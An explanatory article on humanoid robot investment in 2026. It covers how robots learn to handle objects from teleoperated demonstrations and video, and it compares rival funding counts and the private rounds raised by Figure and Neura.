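# Investment in humanoid robots in 2026 and the shortage of robot training data

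## Humanoid robots, how they learn, and how their makers are financed

Venture investors had put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robot startups in 2026 by the end of November, more than double the previous full-year record, according to the Fortune article *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The founders of Dexory, a British maker of warehouse scanning robots, said in the same article that AI for machines lags far behind chatbots because the industry lacks the data to train it.

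A humanoid robot has a human-like torso, two arms and usually two legs, and its makers design it to work in places built for people. It is a form of physical AI, which is AI that perceives the physical world and acts in it through a machine. Other examples are self-driving cars and Dexory's robot, which rolls down warehouse aisles and scans racks up to 60 feet high.

### The human shape and its critics

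The main argument for building robots in a human shape is that stairs, door handles, shelves and tools fit human bodies, so a robot of similar proportions could in principle take over a job without anyone rebuilding the workplace. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, gives roughly this as the purpose of humanoids. A less obvious argument is that the shape helps with training. When the AI company Hugging Face taught a pair of robot arms to fold T-shirts, it chose human-like arms partly because a person can steer them more naturally, according to its public account, *Unfolding Robotics* (2026). The team also expected recordings from one human-like robot to be more useful for training the next one.

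Much of the criticism of humanoid robots is about their legs. Sunday Robotics and Weave Robotics, two makers of home robots, put two arms on a wheeled base, which gives up some flexibility for stability, according to The Robot Report's *2026 State of the Robotics Industry Report* (2026). Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the vacuum-cleaner company iRobot, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that two-legged robots are not yet safe to stand near while they walk. In the same essay, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, he predicts that humanoids will get wheels for feet, "at first two, and later maybe more", and that the meaning of the word "humanoid" will change to include them.

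Other critics would drop the human shape altogether. Rivière and Denain (2026) conclude in *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey of robot abilities for the research group Epoch AI, that it is rarely the best shape for industrial jobs. Their examples of machines that are already worth their cost include Vulcan, a fixed arm that picks and stows goods for Amazon, and Stretch, a Boston Dynamics machine that unloads boxes from containers. Roboticists they interviewed put reliability in such warehouse work above 99%. Homes are different because a robot there has to fit into rooms that nobody will redesign for it, but even the International Federation of Robotics doubts that humanoids will become common household helpers in the near or medium term.

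So a warehouse owner with one job to automate has little reason to pay for a robot with legs and ten fingers. A humanoid makes more sense if it can switch among many jobs, which depends on how it learns them.

### Why walking is easier to learn than handling things

In robotics, manipulation means grasping, moving and assembling objects, as distinct from walking or balancing. Videos of humanoids running and doing backflips show almost nothing about how well they can manipulate objects.

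Robots can learn much of their walking in simulation. A physics program runs a virtual copy of the robot, which can fall many times without damage, and engineers then load the resulting controller into the real machine. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at UC Berkeley, is known for the estimate that robots face a "100,000-year data gap". He said in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) that simulation works pretty well for running and acrobatics but has not worked for useful tasks done with the hands.

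Running is easier to simulate than handling soft objects. A simulator of a running robot mostly has to reproduce a hard floor and the robot's own weight and motors, which its maker knows. Small errors in where the robot goes also tend to be harmless. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass. Hugging Face found that simulators cannot faithfully reproduce how fabric crumples and slides. *SimEX* (2026), a project whose tests include towel folding, attributes the difficulty to small errors. The outcome depends heavily on where the gripper grasps the cloth and the path along which it drags it, and errors in one fold carry over into the next.

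Some companies still use simulation to train robots to handle objects. Skild AI, an American startup, pretrains its models on simulations of many different robot bodies. But most companies in the field also want recordings from the real world.

### Folding a towel

The American humanoid maker Figure has a robot that folds towels. A crumpled towel has no fixed shape and no one correct place to grasp, and a slight slip of a finger can bunch the cloth, as Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* explains. Writing rules for every shape the towel might take would be hopeless.

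A person therefore folds the towel first by teleoperation, which means steering a robot remotely, often to record data. In a common arrangement, the operator moves a pair of small "leader" arms and the robot's arms copy them joint for joint, while a computer stores the camera footage and the arms' movements. Recordings that pair what a robot or person sees with the exact movements made are called action data. Each complete fold counts as one demonstration.

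Hugging Face's T-shirt-folding robot had three cameras, one between the arms and one on each wrist, and no sense of touch. Thirty times a second, the system recorded three pictures and 16 numbers, which were the angles of seven joints in each arm and the opening of each gripper. Hugging Face's recordings held about 14 million of these sets of pictures and numbers. In training, the model receives the pictures, the 16 numbers and the words "fold the t-shirt", and has to produce the next 30 sets of joint and gripper positions, which cover one second of movement. The training procedure then adjusts the model slightly wherever its output differs from what the operator did. Roboticists call this imitation learning. The trained model works the same way with live pictures. It issues a series of motor commands, takes in new pictures, and issues the next series.

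Robots that learn by imitation have trouble recovering from small errors. If the gripper lands slightly off, the towel takes on a shape that no demonstration contains, and the model has nothing to copy. *Simple-to-Complex Structured Demonstrations for Vision-Language-Action Learning* (Qiu and Yu, 2026) reports a severe example from Hiroshima University. A pair of cheap arms trained on 200 demonstrations of complete towel folds failed all 28 trials, most often by picking up the towel and then stopping. With 300 demonstrations organised in stages (first grasp the towel, then spread it flat, then fold it), the robot succeeded in 7 of 28. The second set was also larger, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of staging from that of more data. Of the 21 remaining failures, 19 were failed grasps, which Qiu and Yu attribute largely to a two-finger gripper that struggles to get under thin cloth,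 a problem that more data might not fix.

Hugging Face did much better, though its first attempts were poor. Models trained on all 5,688 demonstrations, about 131 hours, succeeded in at most 40% of trials and never folded a shirt that started out crumpled. The team then selected its best recordings, added new ones in which the operators all folded in much the same way, and trained further on this set of 1,200. Success rose to 90%, including 8 of 10 crumpled shirts. Twenty trials is a small sample, but the improvement is probably too large to be luck, and the second dataset was only about a fifth the size of the first. This suggests that hours of data alone are an unreliable way to compare companies.

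Commercial robots can already fold large numbers of towels, at least when the towels are all alike. Rivière and Denain report that a robot from DYNA Robotics folded over 200,000 towels for ten business clients in three months, with 99% passing quality checks. Mixed laundry is harder. Physical Intelligence, a robotics startup in San Francisco, reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on items like jeans.

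### Pretraining, post-training and the two model designs

Hugging Face started with two models that Physical Intelligence had already trained on data from many robots and tasks. This broad first stage is called pretraining, and adapting a model to a given robot or task, here with the shirt recordings, is called post-training. A robot foundation model is a large model pretrained on varied data and then adapted to many robots and tasks. According to Rivière and Denain, every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks now uses one, though all of them still need task-specific data for the best results. Figure reports that the model behind its package-sorting robot learned to fold towels with no change except a new dataset, but gives no success rate.

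These models come in two main designs. A vision-language-action model turns pictures and an instruction directly into movements. Its builders usually start from a model that already links pictures with text, so that it can recognize a towel and interpret "fold" to some degree before it is trained on any robot data. Most vision-language-action models don't explicitly predict what will happen to the towel next, so *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (Lu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes them as primarily reactive.

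A world-action model predicts future images as well as the robot's movements. Some versions produce both together. Others first generate a short video, such as one of a towel being folded, and then work out which arm movements would lead from one frame to the next. Builders often start from a video generator, which has already learned a lot about how objects move. Predicting images takes extra computing time, and the robot can't always carry out what a convincing video shows.

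### Why the web can train a chatbot but not a robot

A chatbot can learn from any sentence that people have already put online, so its training data needs no operator. It learns by predicting the next word of a web page, and the page already contains the right answer. Producing words is also what the chatbot will later do.

A video of someone folding a towel shows how the cloth and hands move, but it doesn't record the motor commands a robot would need, such as the angle of each joint and the strength of the grip. In an interview, Goldberg makes the same objection to YouTube as a source of robot data, and adds that it is generally very hard to reconstruct three-dimensional motion from flat pictures. Even a perfect reconstruction would describe the motion of a human hand, and the robot may have a two-finger gripper.

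A world-action model can still learn from ordinary video how cloth falls, because that half of the task needs only pictures. Lu and colleagues also describe a method that infers stand-in actions from the change between consecutive frames. Researchers then use a smaller set of robot recordings to match these stand-ins to real commands.

Another option is to film people on purpose, using egocentric video, which is shot from the wearer's point of view while they work with their hands. Oana Jinga, one of Dexory's founders, told Lichtenberg that humanoid makers now give people goggles and gloves to record their movements. Sensors in the gloves, or software that analyses the pictures, estimate where the hands are, and these estimates take the place of motor commands. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes human and robot hands in the same terms, as the position and orientation of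 the wrist and of each of five fingertips, so that one model can train on both. The estimates are an imperfect substitute for motor commands because, as Yuan and colleagues note, even a small error in the estimated pose during contact can change which part of a finger touches the object.

### How the companies raise money

All this costs a lot before a robot brings in any revenue. Hugging Face used eight robot stations and about 1,900 hours of engineering work for a single garment. A company that wants a robot to do many tasks has to pay for similar work on a far larger scale, and it can raise the money in three main ways.

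Suppose a robot maker has 80 million shares, and investors agree that it is worth $800 million, or $10 a share, before any new investment. That $800 million is its pre-money valuation. The company wants to raise another $200 million.

In a venture round it sells 20 million new shares privately, at $10 each, to a few investment funds, which then own a fifth of the company. The post-money valuation, which is the company's value just after the round, including the new money, is $800 million plus $200 million, or $1 billion. This figure applies the price the funds paid per share to all the company's shares. Rounds after the earliest "seed" money are usually lettered in order, starting with Series A. For example, the British company Humanoid raised $152 million in its Series A at a post-money valuation of $1.35 billion, according to Robotics 24/7's *Humanoid raises $152M at $1.35 billion post-money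 valuation*. Subtracting the new money gives a pre-money valuation of about $1.2 billion. If all the money bought new shares, the investors got roughly 11% of the company.

Announced sums do not always arrive at once. A milestone payment is a part of the investment that investors pay only when the company reaches an agreed goal. The invented robot maker might get $120 million on signing and the other $80 million when it delivers its thousandth robot. The company will probably announce the full $200 million. If it never delivers the thousandth robot, it will have received only $120 million, and a post-money valuation based on the cash received would be $920 million.

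The second way is a stock market listing, in which the company sells the same 20 million shares to the public and they then trade on an exchange. To list, it has to publish its revenue, losses and main risks, which a private company can mostly keep to itself. If the price later rises to $15, the market values the company at $1.5 billion, but the company receives no money from the rise unless it sells more shares. Early investors may also sell some of their own shares in the listing and keep the proceeds.

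The third way is to merge with a listed shell company, which has no business of its own. The shell lists first, sells 20 million shares at $10 each, and sets the $200 million aside while its managers look for a private company to merge with. When they choose the robot maker, its owners swap their 80 million shares for 80 million shares in the shell. The robot maker is then on the stock market without a listing of its own, and it too must publish its accounts. The shell's shareholders can usually ask for their money back before the merger goes through. If the holders of 15 million shares do so, they take out $150 million, and the robot maker gets $50 million, less fees, instead of the $200 million available when the deal was announced.

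## How the count of nearly $12 billion was made

Lichtenberg took the figure from Dealroom, an Amsterdam company that sells data on startups. Dealroom tags the companies in its database by what they make. For its humanoid total, it adds up the venture rounds announced by companies with the humanoid tag. The total therefore leaves out untagged companies and unannounced funding, and it doesn't measure how many robots the companies have built or sold.

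It is not entirely clear which companies the humanoid tag should cover. The British company Humanoid, which raised its Series A in July, makes robots on wheels, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *London robotics startup Humanoid raises $152M Series A*. A definition that required legs would exclude it.

On 22 July 2026, Dealroom's total for the year stood at $8.7 billion. About two-thirds of that, or $5.8 billion, had gone to Chinese companies, and 15%, or $1.3 billion, to American ones. Lichtenberg reported the latest total, nearly $12 billion, on 30 November.

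Several of the year's largest rounds probably fall under the tag. Apptronik, an American company, raised about $520 million in February, according to Bloomberg's *Humanoid Firm Apptronik Triples Valuation to Over $5.5 Billion* (2026). TARS, a Chinese company, announced $455 million in April. In June, the German company Neura Robotics announced up to $1.4 billion. The Chinese company AI² Robotics announced several rounds the same month, totaling close to 5 billion yuan (about $700 million), according to Gasgoo's *From "Missing Out" to "Landmines"* (2026). If Dealroom counts all four companies' rounds in full, they make up about a quarter of the November total.

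The American share looks surprisingly small only for humanoids. Prosus Ventures (2026), the venture arm of a Dutch technology group, published Dealroom's figures for robots of all kinds, in which the US has 62% of the money and China 21%. Combined, the two sets of figures show that about half of the Chinese robotics money went to humanoids, compared with roughly 4% of the American money.

The term "venture investors" is also imprecise, because the investors in China include state funds and carmakers. Yicai's *China's Embodied AI Financing Jumps Five Times to Nearly USD14 Billion* (2026) names the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund as a backer of the humanoid maker Galbot and lists SAIC Motor among the industrial investors in the field.

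### Did funding slow down in the autumn?

From 1 January to 22 July, the total grew by about $1.3 billion a month. Over the next 4.3 months, it grew by at most $3.3 billion, or about $0.8 billion a month. At the earlier pace, it would have reached about $14.3 billion by the end of November, roughly $2.3 billion more than was counted.

Late reporting probably explains some of that gap. Companies can announce a round months after closing it, and databases may take longer to find small rounds. Figures from F-Prime, an American venture firm that invests in robotics, give some idea of the size of such corrections. In March, F-Prime's *State of Robotics 2026* (2026) put robotics funding for 2025 at $20.4 billion. By November, the figure had risen 8% to $22.1 billion, according to *Robotics Funding Is Set to Nearly Triple in 2026 to $60.7 Billion* (Faisal, 2026). The most recent months of any count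 are the least complete, so Dealroom's autumn figure may need a bigger correction. But late reporting would explain the whole gap only if Dealroom were missing about 40% of the autumn's money, which seems like a lot.

Late reporting can also make autumn investment look higher than it was. The $3.3 billion is the difference between two totals, so it would include a round from April that Dealroom learned of only in September.

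A few very large rounds can also dominate a monthly average. Without Neura's $1.4 billion, the average up to July would have been about $1.1 billion a month. Tech.eu's *Robotics funding rises to €2.8B from €186M prior period* (2026) gives a more extreme example. Robotics funding was €2.77 billion in the 90 days to 20 August, about 15 times as much as in the previous 90 days, though the number of deals rose only from 13 to 17.

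Still, the deals in China suggest that some of the slowdown is real. Gasgoo counted 38 deals of around 1 billion yuan (about $140 million) in the first half of 2026, or about six a month. In October it counted four, and two of those were totals that the companies had reached by adding several rounds together. Small deals continued as before. That month, 49 Chinese companies in robotics and components disclosed new funding or investment, a third of them at the seed or angel stage. One month is a small sample, and Gasgoo calls its own statistics incomplete. But it also reports that investors now worry more about backing a failure than about missing out, which was their main worry two years ago.

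Funding for robotics startups worldwide still rose, to $9.9 billion in the third quarter from $4.3 billion a year earlier, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Les levées de fonds dans la robotique s’envolent, les usines européennes ralentissent* (2026).

### What the total leaves out, and what it may overstate

The total excludes money raised through stock market listings, because they are not venture rounds. This exclusion matters more in 2026 than it used to. Ten robotics-related companies listed in Hong Kong in the first half of the year and another 16 had filed to do so, Yicai reports, while the humanoid maker Unitree was preparing to list in mainland China. The American company Agility Robotics also chose to go public.

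Dealroom's method also leaves out what large companies such as Tesla spend on their own robots. No one outside Tesla can reliably estimate what it spends on its humanoid, Optimus, because the project is part of a spending programme that also covers self-driving, computing, chips, energy and cars, as Harper points out in *Humanoid Robot Funding Is Accelerating*.

It is less clear whether the total includes companies that make software for many kinds of robot, such as Skild AI and Physical Intelligence, but the country shares give a way to check. Dealroom had counted $1.3 billion for all American humanoid companies by 22 July. *Humanoid Robotics Startup Statistics* (Bonenkamp, 2026) reports that Skild alone raised close to $1.4 billion in January, so the total can't include Skild. The American figure presumably includes Apptronik's $520 million, which wouldn't leave enough room for Physical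 Intelligence's $1 billion round, listed by Faisal among the largest of 2026, unless that round came after 22 July. Including both companies would add $2.4 billion to the total.

Dealroom seems to have counted Neura's round of "up to" $1.4 billion at the full amount, although part of it depends on milestones, as Tech Times' *Neura Robotics Raises Up to $1.4 Billion* (2026) reports. Subtracting the Chinese and US shares from the July total leaves about $1.6 billion for all other countries, and Neura's $1.4 billion and Humanoid's $152 million add up to $1.55 billion. This isn't certain, since the shares are approximate and companies in other countries raised money too. If Dealroom did use the full amount, its count treats money that investors have promised on conditions as money raised.

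Rounds that span two calendar years cause a smaller problem. Apptronik's $520 million extended a $415 million round from February 2025. A database that records both as one round has to put all $935 million in one year, which overstates that year's total and understates the other's.

### Rival counts for 2025

The claim that 2026 more than doubled the record depends on the total for 2025, and on that the counts disagree badly.

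Dealroom has probably raised its 2025 total since it was first reported, either because it found more rounds or because it tagged more companies. If nearly $12 billion is more than double the 2025 total, that total must be below $6 billion. Bonenkamp gives $3.2 billion for 2025, citing coverage of Dealroom's data by the news site Sifted. The 2026 figure would be almost four times that, which would be odd to describe as "more than double".

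Other counts range from about $3 billion to $6.1 billion. The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Global Robotics Industry Funding Report 2025*, which covers more than 17,500 robotics companies, gives a figure near the low end, as does the research platform Tracxn, whose data Statista published. *What are the fundraising trends in the humanoid robotics market?*, from the market research seller New Market Pitch, gives a figure in the middle. The highest figure, $6.1 billion, comes from the financial data company PitchBook and from F-Prime, which uses PitchBook's data.

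| Count | Total for 2025 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Dealroom, earlier figure | $3.2 billion | Venture rounds of companies with the humanoid tag |
| Dealroom, implied in November 2026 | under $6 billion | The same |
| PitchBook | $6.1 billion | 139 deals |
| F-Prime | $6.1 billion | Humanoids and robot foundation models in the Americas, Europe and Israel |
| New Market Pitch | $3.87 billion | 25 deals by companies that make almost nothing but humanoids |
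| Tracxn | over $3 billion | Humanoid startups |
| IEEE Robotics and Automation Society | about $3 billion | Humanoids, as a part of all robotics |

Most of the difference seems to come from how each counter defines a humanoid company. For a related count, New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robot Startup Funding 2025-2026* includes only companies with more than 80% of their business in humanoids, and only disclosed rounds of at least $300,000. PitchBook counts over five times as many deals but only about 1.6 times as much money. If its list contains all of New Market Pitch's 25 deals, the other 114 averaged about $20 million. Most of these deals would be in young companies or in companies that also make other products.

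PitchBook's figure matches F-Prime's $6.1 billion, and it may be the same number under a shorter label. F-Prime's figure includes robot foundation models and leaves out China. If PitchBook's does too, it counts software companies like Skild and excludes the country that, by Dealroom's count, received most of the 2026 money. That would make it a poor baseline for Dealroom's total, even though it is the figure closest to half of $12 billion.

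The counts also differ widely on China. Tracxn counted $4.4 billion for Chinese humanoid companies from 2017 to the middle of 2026, while Dealroom counted about $5.8 billion in less than seven months of 2026 alone. That gap is too large to come from a few late announcements, so either Tracxn is missing many Chinese rounds or Dealroom gives its humanoid tag to many companies that Tracxn files elsewhere. Yicai's figure of nearly $14 billion is for "embodied AI", the usual Chinese term for physical AI, which covers much more than humanoids.

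New Market Pitch's numbers need some care too. Its *All the fundraising deals in the humanoid robotics market* gives $4.3 billion for the five quarters to March 2026, including $1.3 billion in the last quarter. That leaves $3.0 billion for 2025, not $3.87 billion.

The counts that go back further still show funding rising. F-Prime's figure tripled from $2.0 billion in 2024 to $6.1 billion in 2025, and New Market Pitch's rose from $1.24 billion to $3.87 billion. There is less to compare for 2026. New Market Pitch had counted $2.80 billion by May, a pace that would give roughly $6.7 billion over a full year, or about 1.7 times its 2025 total, before Neura's round is added. Funding for humanoids has clearly grown a lot in 2026, but the finding that it more than doubled may depend on which companies Dealroom chose to include.

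### All robotics, with and without Waymo

Totals for all of robotics differ even more. Dealroom had counted $55.8 billion for the year by early June 2026, according to *Robotics Is Rolling in Money* (2026), an article by the German industrial trade fair Hannover Messe. Crunchbase, another startup database, had counted $18.8 billion by June. The newsletter Briefs (2026) reported more than $23 billion on 2 June. F-Prime had counted $50.7 billion by the end of September.

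Waymo, the self-driving taxi company, accounts for a large part of this. It raised $16 billion early in the year, more than Dealroom counted for all humanoid startups by the end of November. The round makes up nearly a third of F-Prime's total. Crunchbase is very unlikely to have included it, because that would leave $2.8 billion for all other companies, and Skild, Apptronik and TARS alone had raised about $2.4 billion.

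Including Waymo can also hide growth in the rest of robotics. In F-Prime's March figures, robotics funding barely changed between 2024 and 2025, going from $19.9 billion to $20.4 billion. But self-driving vehicles received $8.4 billion in 2024, including $5.6 billion for Waymo, and only $0.9 billion in 2025. Funding for everything else grew by about 70%. In 2026, Waymo instead makes growth look larger. Without it, F-Prime's total for nine months is still about $35 billion, compared with $22.1 billion for all of 2025.

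F-Prime's and Dealroom's totals are closer than they look. Faisal describes F-Prime's $50.7 billion as global, but his figures for 2022 to 2024 are identical to those in F-Prime's March series, which covers only the Americas, Europe and Israel. Without China's 21% share, Dealroom's $55.8 billion by early June falls to about $44 billion, which is compatible with F-Prime's $50.7 billion by September. It is hard to tell exactly which month Dealroom's total refers to, because Prosus Ventures, using Dealroom data from July, gives $55 billion, slightly less than the June figure.

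Crunchbase's total is the outlier, and Waymo explains less than half of the gap between it and Dealroom's. The rest is probably because Crunchbase files many companies under other headings, such as cars, defence or AI. Its minimum round size doesn't explain the gap, because Crunchbase counts rounds of $200,000 or more, according to *Early Roomba lore, robotics funding rises, and Waymo invades more cities*, a newsletter from the automation industry association A3, and smaller rounds could never add up to billions.

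Defence companies show how much such choices matter. A firm that builds military drones can count as robotics, aerospace or defence. F-Prime includes defence robots, whose funding rose from just under $1 billion in 2023 to $6.3 billion in 2025, slightly more than humanoids and robot foundation models raised together. Investment in defence technology as a whole, including technology that isn't robotic, is much larger. IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Robotics Roadmaps from Around the World Spotlight of the Month* puts venture investment in it at $19.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone.

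New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the robotics market?* uses a small dataset, and one round by Saronic, which builds unmanned boats for the US Navy, makes up about 45% of the 2026 total. The article puts 2025 "robotics" funding at only $1.46 billion, well below the publisher's own figure for humanoids, so its robotics category evidently leaves out humanoids and most other robots.

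The broad totals differ widely even for 2025, a complete year. F-Prime counts $22.1 billion, PitchBook's *Q4 2025 Robotics & Physical AI VC Trends* reports $27.6 billion over 1,009 deals, and Dealroom reports $30 billion. Keay (2026), who tallies funding rounds month by month in a newsletter, counts about $35 billion. Growth rates that take one year from one source and the next year from another are therefore unreliable.

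### A few companies get most of the money

F-Prime and New Market Pitch agree that the money is concentrated in a small number of rounds. By F-Prime's count, 13 rounds of $100 million or more raised about $5.8 billion in 2025, or 95% of all funding for humanoids and robot foundation models. New Market Pitch found that three rounds supplied nearly 45% of all humanoid funding in the five quarters to March 2026. In the third quarter of 2025, a single round by Figure made up more than 80% of the total.

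Investment in robotics as a whole is only somewhat less concentrated in large rounds. In F-Prime's data for 2025, 29 rounds above $150 million accounted for about two-thirds of the money. Rounds below $50 million have brought in roughly the same amount each year since 2021, so the growth of the last two years came entirely from larger ones. Faisal cites Sanjay Aggarwal, the F-Prime partner who wrote the report, as saying that about four in five dollars invested in 2026 went into rounds of $100 million or more.

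This makes the total a poor measure of how a typical humanoid startup is doing. It mostly reflects what a small group of investors think of perhaps one or two dozen companies. If two or three of those companies had raised their money a few months later, the total for 2026 would be quite different.

Aggarwal also warns that enthusiasm for humanoids exceeds what they can do in production today. The warning deserves some weight because F-Prime has robotics companies in its portfolio and would gain from more enthusiasm. Hannover Messe made a similar complaint in June, citing an assessment that the supply of humanoids already exceeded demand, with factories running but too few paid orders.

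The annual *State of AI* report included a mistaken prediction against humanoid funding. Its *Why we were wrong about humanoids* concludes that the prediction treated two questions as one, whether the robots will work commercially and whether investors will keep paying for the attempt, and that the answers can differ for several years.

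## Figure and Neura: two private rounds above $1 billion

In September 2025, Figure announced that investors had committed more than $1 billion at a post-money valuation of $39 billion. Neura, which sells robot arms and mobile robots as well as humanoids, announced a round of up to $1.4 billion in June 2026. Its valuation was about $7 billion, less than a fifth of Figure's.

### What the money bought

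At Figure's $39 billion valuation, $1 billion buys about 2.6% of the company. Figure raised $675 million in 2024, according to The Next Web's *Nscale is selling Figure $3.5bn of compute and buying a stake*, and State of AI gives the valuation in that round as $2.6 billion. If that was the post-money value, the 2024 investors got about 26% of Figure, ten times the stake for about two-thirds of the money. Figure's share price rose roughly 15-fold in the nineteen months between the rounds.

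Figure needed buyers for only one share in 39 to be valued at $39 billion. In a sale that small, the most optimistic investors set the price, so nobody knows whether the other shares would sell for as much.

Figure's valuation may not have risen since 2025. In October 2026, Nvidia was in talks to invest another $1 billion, according to The News International's *Nvidia eyes major investment in Figure AI robotics* (2026). Blake's *Figure AI Investment from Nvidia Values Firm at $38B* (2026) puts the valuation at $38 billion before the new money, which would make a share about 3% cheaper than in 2025. But Blake's number could be an old one, because adding $1 billion to it gives exactly the 2025 valuation. On 6 December, Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026) still gave Figure's latest valuation as $39 billion.

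Figure has probably raised some new money anyway. *Figure Commits $3.5 Billion To Nvidia-Backed Nscale* (Koetsier, 2026) put the total it had raised by September at $1.9 billion. Two months later, Figure's founder and chief executive, Brett Adcock, told employees that the company had more than $2 billion in cash (Koetsier, 2026, *Figure CEO Brett Adcock*). A company that has spent four years building robots is very unlikely to hold more cash than it ever raised, so either investors put in more that autumn or the $1.9 billion total was too low.

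Neura's valuation is less certain because the company didn't publish one. NDTV's *German Firm Neura Robotics Gets $1.4 Billion In Funding* cites an unnamed source who told CNBC it was almost $7 billion, and The Next Web's *NEURA Robotics raises up to $1.4B in record robotics round* credits a similar figure to Bloomberg. The full $1.4 billion would buy investors 20% of Neura if $7 billion is the post-money value, or about 17% if it is the pre-money value.

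### Neura's milestones

The milestones attached to Neura's round concern the company's performance, according to NDTV. Neura has not disclosed their details, how much of the money depends on them, or how much investors have paid so far. GTAI's *Robotics Company Sets New German VC Financing Record* (2026), from the German government's trade and investment agency, calls the round the largest ever in Germany but says only that it "could bring in" $1.4 billion.

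The difference could be large. If investors agreed on a pre-money value of $5.6 billion and paid half the money on signing, they would own about 11% of Neura, and the post-money valuation would be $6.3 billion until the company earned the other half.

Neura plans to raise its production capacity to 6,000 humanoids in 2026, according to *Germany's Neura Robotics Hits $7B Valuation, Plans to Build 6,000 Humanoid Robots* (Curry, 2026). If the milestones measure production capacity, meeting them would show investors that Neura can build robots, but not that customers keep using them, which is harder to achieve.

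The size of Neura's order book is equally unclear. In its announcement of the round, Neura Robotics puts its "orderbook and strategic deployment pipeline" at more than $1 billion. An order book normally means signed orders, while a pipeline includes sales that a company still hopes to make, and Neura doesn't say how much of the total comes from each. In the same announcement, one of the investors, InterAlpen Partners, credits Neura with a "multi-billion Euro order book", which would make Neura's own figure a surprising understatement.

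### Investors who also do business with the companies

Parkway Venture Capital led Figure's round, which also included Macquarie Capital, Intel Capital, Salesforce, and the venture arms of LG and T-Mobile. Neura's investors included the European Investment Bank, the chip fund imec.xpand, and the investment firm Lingotto Horizon. Several of the best-known investors in the two rounds also sell to the company they invested in, or might buy from it.

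| Investor | Invested in | Other business with the company |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Figure and Neura | Chips that train Figure's models and run inside its robots; technology partner of Neura |
| Qualcomm | Figure and Neura | Computing hardware for Neura's platform |
| Amazon | Neura, and Figure in 2024 | Cloud computing for Neura; may try Neura's robots in its warehouses |
| Bosch | Neura | Joint work on humanoid software since January 2026; makes sensors and drives |
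| Schaeffler | Neura | Technology partner; makes mechanical parts that humanoids need |
| Tether | Neura | Software for running AI on the robot and for payments by machines |
| Brookfield | Figure | Homes in which Figure films people; may use its robots |
| Nscale | Figure, from September 2026 | At least $3.5 billion of computing power |

An ordinary fund makes money on Figure only if the shares rise, but a supplier that invests can also profit from what it sells to the company. Suppose a chipmaker invests $100 million in a robot company, which spends all of it on the chipmaker's products. If those products cost $40 million to make, the chipmaker has recovered $60 million of its investment, even if the robot company's shares end up worthless. It can therefore reasonably pay a price per share that would be a bad deal for an ordinary fund.

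Nvidia's investment is good evidence that it wants robot makers as customers, but much weaker evidence that Figure is worth $39 billion. Nvidia and Qualcomm backed both companies, and Amazon, whose Industrial Innovation Fund invested in Figure in 2024, later backed Neura. Investors who fund competitors are betting more on humanoids in general than on either company's plan.

The deal with Nscale, a London cloud company, is the most circular, because Nvidia has invested in both the seller and the buyer of a contract for its own hardware. Nscale (2026) announced in September that Figure had committed to an initial $3.5 billion of computing on Nvidia chips, with the intent to go beyond $6 billion, and that Nscale would become a Figure shareholder. Neither company disclosed the size of the stake. The Next Web reports that some people on Wall Street think arrangements like this make demand look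 larger than it is. Nscale had a particular reason to want large contracts, because it was preparing to list on the stock market when it signed this one.

Still, a supplier's investment is some evidence of a company's prospects. Bosch and Schaeffler run factories, and engineers who work on Neura's robots can notice faults that a fund manager would miss. Parkway, the investment firm that led Figure's round, has nothing obvious to sell to Figure.

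An order from a shareholder is also weaker evidence of demand than the same order from a company that owns no shares. If Amazon buys Neura's robots, the order will make Amazon's own stake more valuable. In the funding announcement, Bosch and Schaeffler praise the partnership but don't commit to buying any particular number of robots. BMW, Figure's best-known customer, is not among the investors that Figure named in 2025, so its interest is better evidence of demand, although neither company has said what BMW pays.

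### Training halls and paid filming

Neura and Figure both spend part of their money on training data but collect it differently. Neura is building halls it calls gyms, where robots practise complex tasks in controlled surroundings, and it also uses simulation. The company wants its robots to share what they learn there through a software platform, the Neuraverse.

In April 2026, seven weeks before the funding round, Amazon's cloud business agreed to run the Neuraverse and connect the gyms to its tools for training AI models. Amazon (2026) also says it will "explore" using Neura's robots in some of its warehouses, which would give Neura data from real work. Amazon will earn cloud fees from the agreement even if it never uses the robots.

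Figure has mostly turned to filming people for training data. In September 2025, it began recording first-person video of people's daily routines in homes owned by Brookfield, a property and investment group with more than 100,000 residential units. Figure's *Project Go-Big* reports that a model trained only on such video could steer a robot through a cluttered home on commands like "go to the fridge". For this task, the model output a walking speed and direction, so the experiment did not test manipulation. Figure gives no success rate.

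The second project, described in Figure's *Introducing Index*, is much larger. It is a phone app, public since August 2026, that pays people to film themselves cooking, cleaning, folding laundry or stocking shelves. Figure says it built the app because the data it had tried to buy was too scarce, too uniform or too low in quality. By August, people had uploaded 16 million videos and earned $15 million, a little under a dollar per video.

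The app was then taking in 30 minutes of video every second, or about 43,000 hours a day. By comparison, Hugging Face's first set of T-shirt demonstrations totaled 131 hours. Koetsier reports that by November the rate had risen to 81 minutes a second and the total to 37.5 million videos.

Only some of the uploaded footage is usable as training data. Figure runs software that removes poor footage, has staff check samples for fraud, and discards clips that are too similar to ones it already has. It hasn't published how much remains. The remaining footage lacks motor commands, and experiments on learning from human video have only begun to measure how much that matters. Figure also collects action data in the usual way, and has advertised one-month contracts for people to wear sensors and guide a robot through human-like motions.

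The gyms have roughly the opposite strengths. A robot that practises in a hall can record its own joint positions and, with the right sensors, how hard it grips. Neura appears to want such data, since the model it presented in October combines touch and hearing with 3D vision, according to *NEURA Robotics stellt Neuron AI vor* (2026). But every hour of practice takes up a robot, and a hall can't match the variety of kitchens in the 108 countries where people had downloaded Figure's app by August. Neura's funding announcement doesn't include the number of hours its gyms have recorded, so nobody outside the company can compare the two approaches by results.

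### What the robots have done at work

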